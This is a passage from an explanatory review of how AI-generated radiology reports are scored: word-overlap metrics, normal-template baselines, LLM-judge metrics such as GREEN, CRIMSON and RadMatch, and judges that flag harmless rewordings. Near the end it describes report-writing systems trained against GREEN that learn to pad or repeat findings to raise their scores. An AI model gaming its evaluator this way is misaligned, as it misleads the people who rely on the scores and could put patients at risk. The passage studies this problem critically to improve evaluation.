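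Developers can also choose a clinical metric that favors their own system. Mall and colleagues' table for ReXGradient, a public chest X-ray benchmark, compares nine systems. Their own, HR1.5+, ranks eighth on both BLEU and ROUGE-L but first on a score from an LLM judge, which rated 73.0% of its answers correct. CheXOne-Reasoning ranks first on BLEU and ROUGE-L and gets 65.0% from the judge. This isn't clear evidence that word overlap hid the best system, because Mall and colleagues' main automatic score, which compares extracted findings, also ranks HR1.5+ eighth. They argue that this score works poorly on ReXGradient because many of the benchmark's references are highly structured, and they may be right. But HR1.5+ ranks first only on the company's own judge, and it would take an independent count of errors to show whether it is the best system.

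### Adding a normal template to the table

A simple check for these problems is to write one normal report, submit it for every patient, and score it like any other system. If this template scores well, a high score is possible without looking at the image. If the template is correct for most patients but scores badly, the metric is probably measuring the wording.

Corbière and colleagues did this for ten chest X-ray systems and 13 CT systems, using a separate template for each dataset. For chest X-rays, the template was the most common normal findings section in the training reports. They then used RadMatch to count clinically significant errors per report.

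On MIMIC-CXR, the template leaves 2.53 significant errors per report. Of the ten systems, only CheXagent-2 3B (2.08), CheXOne (2.27) and MAIRA-2 (2.28) leave fewer. Those three also have the highest ROUGE-L scores, although in a different order. But the template is seventh of eleven on ROUGE-L, and some systems above it, such as Lingshu-7B, leave more errors.

The CT results are much worse. Of 41 runs (one system on one dataset), 38 left significantly more errors than the template, one tied with it and two did better. Both of those were on CT-RATE, from which this table shows a selection:

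| Source of the report | Significant errors | Missed or contradicted | Unsupported or misstated | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NV-Reason-CT | 1.67 | 1.29 | 0.38 | 0.250 |
| nnFoundationViT | 1.91 | 1.34 | 0.57 | 0.398 |
| empty report | 2.09 | 2.09 | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| normal template | 2.11 | 1.85 | 0.26 | 0.448 |
| HoloCT-4B | 2.19 | 1.59 | 0.60 | 0.421 |
| BTB3D | 3.86 | 1.81 | 2.05 | 0.299 |

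The template has the highest ROUGE-L of the twelve entries in the full comparison. NV-Reason-CT has the fewest errors but ranks eighth on ROUGE-L, below BTB3D, which has the most errors. A developer who chose between NV-Reason-CT and BTB3D by ROUGE-L would have picked BTB3D, which has more than twice as many significant errors.

In one comparison on CTRG-Chest, the template's ROUGE-L is 0.518 and the best system's is 0.184. The template came directly from the dataset's training reports, and none of the systems had trained on them, so most of the gap is probably due to reporting style. DiffVP, which was evaluated on CTRG-Chest and one other dataset, did train on it. Without a template row in DiffVP's table, a reader can't tell how much of a BLEU gain on CTRG-Chest comes from learning the style and how much from reading the scans.

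The template is a harsh standard in one respect, because counting errors favors reports that say little. On CT-RATE, an empty report leaves about as many errors as the template, and on two other CT datasets it leaves exactly as many. On MIMIC-CXR, the template conveys only 13% of the significant findings, while CheXagent-2 3B conveys 49%. A hospital that considers a missed finding worse than a false one would rank the systems differently. If a false finding counts a quarter as much as a missed one, 13 of the 41 CT runs beat the template, and if it counts half as much, seven do.

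The comparison also assumes that the references are complete, but some of the "unsupported" findings may be real ones that the radiologist left out. Corbière and colleagues calculated what share of these findings would have to be excused for the best run to tie with the template. It was 3% on Merlin-CT, so the result there is close, but 43% on CTRG-Chest and 69% on AMOS-MM.

A template row can also make some clinical metrics look bad. GREEN and RadGraph F1 rank the template first on three of the four CT datasets, one more than ROUGE-L does. This ranking is partly justified, because the template does leave fewer errors than most of these systems. A comparison of disease labels puts the template last wherever Corbière and colleagues computed it, because a report that mentions no diseases can never match one. From the two kinds of score together, a reader can correctly conclude that the template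 is safe but useless.

The template's error rate also shows how hard a dataset is. The template averages 0.38 significant errors per report on the Indiana University X-rays, where most patients are healthy, and 5.34 on Merlin-CT. On the Indiana set, no system is significantly better than the template, and CheXOne, which has the highest ROUGE-L, is significantly worse. A new system with 0.4 errors per report would look excellent next to the MIMIC-CXR results, but on the Indiana set it would be no better than the template.

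### What a usable table states

A reader can do something with a table of scores if it includes:

- The exact variant of each metric, such as corpus-level BLEU-4 on lowercased text, METEOR 1.5, or CIDEr-D.
- The toolkit and its version, and which rows the developers computed themselves and which they copied from other papers.
- The part of the report they scored (findings, impression or both), the test exams, and any overlap between those exams and a system's training data.
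- The same scores for a normal template, and preferably for an empty report too.
- Clinically significant errors per report, with missed and false findings in separate columns, and the name of whoever or whatever counted them. The judge matters here: on the same 300 CT reports, Corbière and colleagues' method counted 2.18 errors per report with one language model and 2.91 with another.

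## Choosing measures that count clinical errors

A replacement for word overlap should give the correct report in reverse order a high score and the report with the false pneumothorax a low one. The fast replacements do this only partly. The measures that do it almost completely use a large language model as a judge, which also makes mistakes.

### Similar words, disease labels and clinical terms

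BERTScore compares words by similarity of meaning instead of exact match. A language model turns each word of the candidate and reference reports into an embedding, a list of numbers that also reflects the surrounding words. BERTScore matches each candidate word to the reference word with the closest embedding and averages the similarities to get precision. It then matches each reference word to the closest candidate word in the same way to get recall, and combines the two in an F-score.

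BLEU gives "tiny" no credit when the reference has "small", whereas BERTScore gives it most of the credit. But BERTScore compares embeddings that a language model learned from how people use words, and radiologists use "left" and "right" in similar sentences. The two words therefore get similar embeddings, and putting an effusion on the wrong side probably lowers the score about as little as writing "tiny" for "small".

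CheXbert F1 ignores wording almost entirely. CheXbert is a neural network that marks 14 categories in a report, such as pleural effusion and fracture, as present, absent or uncertain. The evaluator runs it on both reports and computes an F1 over the labels. "No pneumothorax" and "large pneumothorax" get opposite labels, so the measure handles negation, and the order of the statements should not matter. If the F1 counts only categories marked present, the example report with the false pneumothorax scores 0.67 and the one that omits the effusion scores 0. The report with the wrong side scores 1, because the labels don't include the side. Ostmeier and colleagues also criticize the short list of categories. There is no label for a kidney stone on an abdominal scan, for example.

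RadGraph F1 covers more of the text. A model trained on human-annotated reports picks out the anatomical and clinical terms, marks each observation as present, absent or uncertain, and links related terms, such as "small" and "effusion". The F1 score measures how many of these terms and links the two reports share. Writing "right" for "left" lowers the score, but so does writing "tiny" for "small". Each changes one term and its link, so the harmless change lowers the score about as much as the dangerous one. *ReFINE* attributes the weaknesses of both CheXbert and RadGraph to their fixed lists and strict matching rules.

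These three measures always return the same score for the same descriptions, which makes them useful for daily checks during development. None of them accounts for whether an error matters to the patient.

### RadFact and GREEN

RadFact's text scores use the same two-way check as its box scores, but without the boxes. A language model splits each report into single-finding phrases and decides whether the other report supports each one. An invented finding lowers precision, and a missing one lowers recall. Corbière and colleagues point out that each decision is only yes or no, so the scores don't show the type or severity of an error.

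GREEN adds both. Ostmeier and colleagues asked GPT-4 to analyze 100,000 pairs of chest X-ray reports and trained a smaller model to imitate its answers. The smaller model lists the errors in a candidate report, sorts them into the six ReXVal types, separates clinically significant errors from insignificant ones, and counts the findings that match:

> GREEN = matched findings / (matched findings + significant errors)

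The score is 0 if nothing matches. An insignificant error costs nothing, so "tiny" for "small" should be free.

The program also groups the explanations of errors across a test set and prints a typical one for each type. In one sample summary, the typical false finding is "small right pleural effusion". A developer can then look for the cause in the training data. An average BLEU score would not reveal this error.

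GREEN gives every significant error the same weight, so an invented rib fracture counts as much as an invented large pneumothorax. It is weakest at counting misplaced findings, where its counts differed from the radiologists' average by 0.21 per report, against 0.13 to 0.16 for the individual radiologists. It did worse outside chest X-rays. On 15 pairs of abdominal CT reports with about nine significant errors each, its count was off by 5.3 on average, and by 3.1 after further training on other kinds of scans.

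### CRIMSON's weights

In CRIMSON, the cost of an error depends on how much the finding matters. Baharoon and colleagues give GPT-5.2 both reports and, when available, the patient's age and the reason for the exam. It extracts the abnormal findings and gives each one a weight w:

| Weight | Kind of finding | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | urgent | tension pneumothorax |
| 0.5 | changes treatment or follow-up, but not urgent | lung nodule, moderate effusion |
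| 0.25 | worth recording, needs no action | correctly placed tube |
| 0 | expected or harmless | worn spine |

A finding that appears in both reports earns credit. A significant mistake in one of its details, such as the side, adds 0.5 to a penalty E, and a negligible one adds nothing:

> credit = w × w / (w + E)

The score then combines the total credit C, the total weight F of the false findings, and the total weight W of the reference's abnormal findings:

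> S = (C − F) / W

If S is negative, the final score is −A / (1 + A), where A = F − C, so it can approach −1 but never reach it. If the reference has no abnormal finding, a candidate without false findings scores 1. For any other reference, a normal template would score 0. Baharoon and colleagues argue that a radiologist would probably spend more effort correcting a report with a negative score than filling in the template.

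If the effusion and the fracture in the example report each have a weight of 0.5 and the pneumothorax has a weight of 1.0, W is 0.5, because the effusion is the reference's only abnormal finding.

- Wrong side: the credit is 0.5 × 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.25, so the score is 0.25 / 0.5 = 0.5.
- Omission: there is no credit and no false finding, so the score is 0.
- False fracture: the credit of 0.5 and the false weight of 0.5 cancel out, so the score is 0.
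- Omission and false fracture: C is 0 and F is 0.5, so A is 0.5 and the score is −0.5 / 1.5 = −0.33.
- False pneumothorax: C is 0.5 and F is 1.0, so A is again 0.5 and the score is −0.33.

### RadMatch's three steps

RadMatch, by Corbière and colleagues, splits the judge's work into steps and stores the result of each one:

1. Extract. A language model reads each report separately and lists its findings, including the normal ones. For each finding it records the side, any measurement, any change since the last exam, and an urgency level: critical, urgent, notable or routine.
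2. Match. The model groups findings about the same structure and abnormality, however the radiologist worded them. "Moderate bilateral effusions" can match a small right effusion and a moderate left one together. A program checks that every finding appears in a group or on the list of unmatched findings, and repeats the call if one is missing.
3. Grade. Fixed rules compare status, side and most numbers. The model grades the rest, such as the exact place, the severity and the diagnosis, and calls a difference major if it would change what the doctor does.

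Every error on a finding above the routine level counts as significant. RadMatch reports these errors in two groups: findings the candidate missed or contradicted, and findings the reference does not support. A finding reported on the wrong side goes in the first group because the candidate fails to convey what the radiologist reported, but the stored record still shows that the side was wrong.

Developers can use those records to decide what to fix. NV-Reason-CT, which had the fewest errors on CT-RATE, gave a size for only 13 of the 1,852 measured findings it matched on abdominal scans from Merlin-CT, so it has to learn to measure. nnFoundationViT gave most sizes but got only 58% of them right, so it has to measure more accurately.

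### The seven versions again

The next table shows what the four judges would return if they read the reports as a radiologist would and treated each statement as one finding:

| Version | Change | RadFact precision | RadFact recall | GREEN | CRIMSON | RadMatch missed | RadMatch unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | reverse order | 4/4 | 4/4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | "tiny" for "small" | 4/4 | 4/4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
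| 3 | wrong side | 3/4 | 3/4 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | omission | 3/3 | 3/4 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | false finding | 4/5 | 4/4 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | omission and false finding | 3/4 | 3/4 | 0.60 | −0.33 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | false pneumothorax | 3/4 | 3/4 | 0.75 | −0.33 | 0 | 1 |

All four metrics rank the two correct reports first, which none of the word-overlap metrics did. CRIMSON's order is the most sensible because it alone ranks the report with a false pneumothorax below the one that names the wrong side. GREEN gives those two reports the same score, and RadFact gives both the same score as the report with two errors.

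CRIMSON still gives the omission and the false finding the same score. RadMatch's two counts separate them, and so do RadFact's precision and recall. A single number can't do this reliably, however carefully its designers choose the weights, because different errors can lower the score by the same amount.

The tie also depends on the assumed weights. Baharoon and colleagues name moderate effusions as an example of the 0.5 group, so a judge could reasonably give a small effusion 0.25. The omission would then stay at 0, while the false fracture would fall to −0.20 and the false pneumothorax to −0.43. The formula can also give a more harmful error a higher score. If the reference's only finding is a pneumothorax and the candidate puts it on the wrong side, the score is 1 / (1 + 0.5), or 0.67. An effusion on the wrong side scores 0.5, although the pneumothorax error is much worse because it could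 lead to a chest tube in the wrong side.

Some other judges score several aspects separately. *GEMA-Score* (Zhang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) computes one F1 each for disease, location, severity and uncertainty, and lists the false and omitted findings. But a fifth of its total depends on language quality, so a fluent report with no correct finding could still get 0.2. *ReFINE* trains a model to return one score per error type, but it doesn't list the errors behind each score, so a radiologist can't check the scores.

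### What RadJudge tests

CRIMSON passed all 30 RadJudge cases, far more than BLEU, ROUGE-L or the other clinical metrics. GREEN came second with 10, followed by CheXbert with 8, BERTScore with 6 and RadGraph F1 with 5. Like CRIMSON, GREEN passed all three cases about location, but CheXbert, BERTScore and RadGraph F1 passed none of them.

The test that Baharoon and colleagues wrote favors their own metric, CRIMSON, in two ways. Three of the cases depend on the patient's age or the reason for the exam, which the other metrics don't take as input. And where the radiologists considered two reports equally good, a metric has to score them within 0.01 of each other. That is easy for CRIMSON, which gives harmless differences a weight of zero, and nearly impossible for a similarity score like BERTScore.

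CRIMSON did less well when another group tested it. *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* reports that it agreed with radiologists less closely than GREEN on two other datasets, one covering nine kinds of imaging. The comparison is a bit unfair to CRIMSON, because it ran on language models other than GPT-5.2 and its developers wrote its rules only for chest X-rays. But a hospital that wants to evaluate MRI reports can't assume the measure that did best on RadJudge is the best choice.

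### Judges that flag harmless changes

An LLM judge has to notice serious errors and also ignore differences that don't matter. *Beyond Scalar Scores* tests both on the ReEvalMed report pairs. Eight language models listed the differences in each pair and graded each one. If a model graded any difference as significant, the whole pair counted as flagged. For measures that return a number, the study picked the cutoff that best balanced the two rates. These are some of the results:

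| Judge | Serious errors flagged | Harmless differences accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.5% | 84.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.0% | 57.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.5% | 42.5% |
| Hulu-Med-32B | 100.0% | 23.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 96.5% | 8.0% |
| CRIMSON | 75.0% | 80.5% |
| RadFact | 80.0% | 56.0% |
| GREEN | 53.5% | 41.5% |
| BLEU | 19.0% | 19.0% |

Most of the language models caught nearly every serious error, but they also treated many harmless rewordings as serious errors. Hulu-Med-32B is a medical model, so medical training alone doesn't solve the problem. BLEU does worse than chance, partly because the harmless pairs are short.

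How far a judge's flags can be trusted depends on how common serious errors are. Suppose 200 of 1,000 generated reports contain a serious error and the other 800 differ from the reference only in harmless ways. At the rates in the table, GPT-5.1 would flag 657 reports, and 30% of those would contain a serious error. Claude Sonnet 4.5 would flag 311, and 59% of those would. A judge that flags harmless differences penalizes a system for not writing like the radiologist, which is the main complaint about BLEU.

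Splitting the job into two calls, one to find the differences and one to grade them, did not reliably help. It raised GPT-5.1's share of accepted harmless differences from 42.5% to 69.5% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 84.0% to 51.0%. Training a small model worked better. After training on 4,000 synthetic pairs, MedGemma-4B flagged 75.5% of the serious errors and accepted 80.0% of the harmless differences. These results may overstate its accuracy, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the instructions for the training pairs after analyzing the test examples, although it was not allowed to reuse them.

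All of these models date from 2025, and newer ones may judge harmless differences better. But Corbière and colleagues found that newer models did not clearly agree with radiologists more than older ones did. GPT-6 Astra did about as well as Qwen3.8-27B, an open model that runs on a hospital's own computers.

### Missed findings and padded reports

*Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* found that most LLM judges counted too many errors in reports with fewer than six and too few in reports with more than six, which makes good and bad systems look more alike than they are. In tests with one to three planted errors per report, the judges found most of the invented findings but undercounted omissions when a report had more than one. Letting the judge reason for longer didn't reliably help, and it cut Claude Opus's agreement with radiologists by more than half.

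Overall scores also track missed findings poorly on CT. Corbière and colleagues compared each judge's overall score with the radiologists' count of each error type on their 300 body CT reports. RadMatch's score tracked false findings well, with a tau of 0.63. But no judge's score had a tau above 0.18 for missed findings or 0.20 for misplaced ones, while the radiologists agreed with each other at 0.66 on both. More than half of the marked errors were false findings, so any overall score mostly reflects those. The test didn't include RadMatch's separate count of missed findings, which might do better.

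A judge's scores also become less trustworthy once developers train a system to raise them, as the lengthened CheXalign reports showed. GREEN's formula can reward repetition. The example report with the wrong side has three matched findings and one error, so it scores 3/4. If the system repeats the three correct statements and the judge counts them again, the score rises to 6/7, or 0.86. *CheXalign* (2024) reports that GREEN scores tended to rise with report length under all but one of its training methods. Choosing the training settings with a length-corrected version of GREEN led to much less added text.

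Corbière and colleagues tested padding on the ReXVal reports. Repeating each report raised its GREEN score by 0.08 on average but changed RadMatch's error count by only 0.02, because a repeated finding matches the same reference finding. This is reassuring, but training a model against RadMatch may still expose a weakness that the three fixed kinds of padding did not, because training generates many wordings and reinforces those that score well.

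### What the extra steps buy

Corbière and colleagues also gave the language model used in RadMatch both reports and asked it, in a single call, for the number of clinically significant errors. This agreed with radiologists about as well as RadMatch's multi-step method on all four sets, with differences of at most 0.04 in the main comparisons.

But the single call overcounted significant errors. On body CT, the radiologists counted 0.77 significant errors per report and 2.64 errors in total. The single call, prompted to count only significant errors, returned 2.40, so it was in effect counting nearly all errors. RadMatch returned 1.15. A developer who only needs to rank reports could use the single call, but telling a hospital how many significant errors to expect requires something closer to RadMatch.

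The record also lets reviewers check the errors. Three radiologists reviewed RadMatch's decisions on 60 exams and confirmed 93.6% of the errors it had counted. They agreed less often with its grades, confirming only 75 of 100 errors that RadMatch had graded as significant. Both rates are probably somewhat high, because the radiologists saw each decision before judging it, and people tend to agree with a decision they have already seen.

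### Cost, versions and the reference

Judge models are slower than metrics that count matching words. Ostmeier and colleagues measured about 0.015 seconds per report for ROUGE and about one second for GREEN when it processes several reports at once. RadMatch takes about four seconds per body CT report when it processes 32 reports in parallel on two consumer graphics cards. At those speeds, scoring one system's reports on the 1,549 CT-RATE exams takes about an hour and 40 minutes with RadMatch and about 23 seconds with ROUGE. The longer time is acceptable for a published comparison but inconvenient for a check after every small change.

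Changing the judge is a bigger problem than waiting for its results. As on CT, RadMatch's average count on the ReXVal reports depends on the language model behind it, ranging from 1.40 to 1.62 among strong ones. That difference of 0.22 is about as large as the gap between the best and third-best systems on MIMIC-CXR, so scoring competing systems with different judges could reverse their order. A company can also change the model behind an online service, whereas a hospital can keep a copy of an open model and use it unchanged for years. A local model also lets the hospital avoid sending patients' reports to an outside company.

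Even with a fixed judge, scores vary a little between runs. RadMatch gave the same count in every run for 99.5% of the chest X-ray reports but 76% of the CT reports. Corbière and colleagues suggest treating differences below about 0.06 errors per report as noise. CRIMSON was less stable, giving the same score in every run for 62% of the ReXVal reports and 19% of the CT reports.

All of these judges rely on the reference report. In one CT-RATE case, RadMatch counted a feeding tube as a false finding because the radiologist had not mentioned it. The patient was on a breathing machine, so the tube may well have been there. Someone would have to look at the scan to find out, because the judge only compares two texts.

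### Which measures to report

The right numbers depend on what the system is for.

| Use | Main numbers | Also report |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts that a radiologist edits | significant errors per report, missed and unsupported separately, next to a normal template | wrong sides and places, editing time |
| Triage, or choosing which exam to read first | share of urgent findings caught, and false alarms, for each finding | results by hospital and type of scanner |
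| Research | the same counts as for drafts, from one fixed judge, on at least two datasets | RadGraph F1, and BLEU-4 and ROUGE-L with their settings |

Counting invented and missed findings separately matters for drafts because radiologists can delete an invented finding more easily than they can notice a missing one. A draft with fewer errors than a template still may not save time, so a hospital should measure how long its radiologists take with and without the drafts.

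For triage, an average error count over all reports is close to useless. If ten of 1,000 patients have a pneumothorax and the system misses five of them, the average rises by only 0.005 errors per report, which is too small to distinguish from noise. The share of pneumothoraces caught, however, falls to 50%. RadMatch can compute this share over all critical and urgent findings, and for the machine-written chest X-ray reports in RadEvalExpert it was only 20%. If the system only has to sort exams, it may be simpler to have it give a yes or no for each urgent finding instead of writing text, and to check those answers against radiologists' readings.

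For research, the following order of work should catch most problems before anyone compares systems:

1. Score an empty report and a normal template along with the systems.
2. Test the judge on reports from the same hospital and type of scan. Take about 50 reference reports, reorder or reword some of them, and plant one wrong side, one omission or one false finding in each of the others. A judge that flags the rewordings or misses the planted errors needs a better prompt or a replacement.
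3. Score every system with the same judge, and publish its name, its version and the prompt.
4. Have radiologists read a sample of the reports, including some that the judge considered perfect. Omissions that the judge overlooked can only turn up there.

If a second judge gives a different ranking, the honest result is that the systems are too close to call.

Radiologists must read the cases themselves before any system writes reports for real patients. *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* warns against using automatic metrics to certify systems for clinical use. Radiologists are also needed when nobody has tested the LLM judge on that kind of scan, when the difference between two systems' scores is within the noise, and when the judge's score served as a training reward. They should have the image as well as the two texts, and should see the judge's verdict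 only after assessing the report themselves. Two readers per report are better than one, because radiologists often disagree about which errors are significant.

Rarer errors require reading more reports. If radiologists read 300 generated reports and find no invented pneumothorax, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, since the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is roughly 3 divided by the number of reports. For a hospital with 50,000 chest X-rays a year, that could mean up to 500 invented pneumothoraces annually.

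BLEU is still worth reporting in research, in a secondary column and with its exact settings. It takes very little compute, gives the same result every time, allows a rough comparison with older papers, and reveals when a system has started to produce empty reports. Developers can also tell from a sudden change in BLEU between two versions of a system that its writing style has changed, which is useful when an LLM judge may be penalizing rewordings. But nobody should use BLEU to choose between two systems, and a hospital deciding whether to buy one can ignore it.
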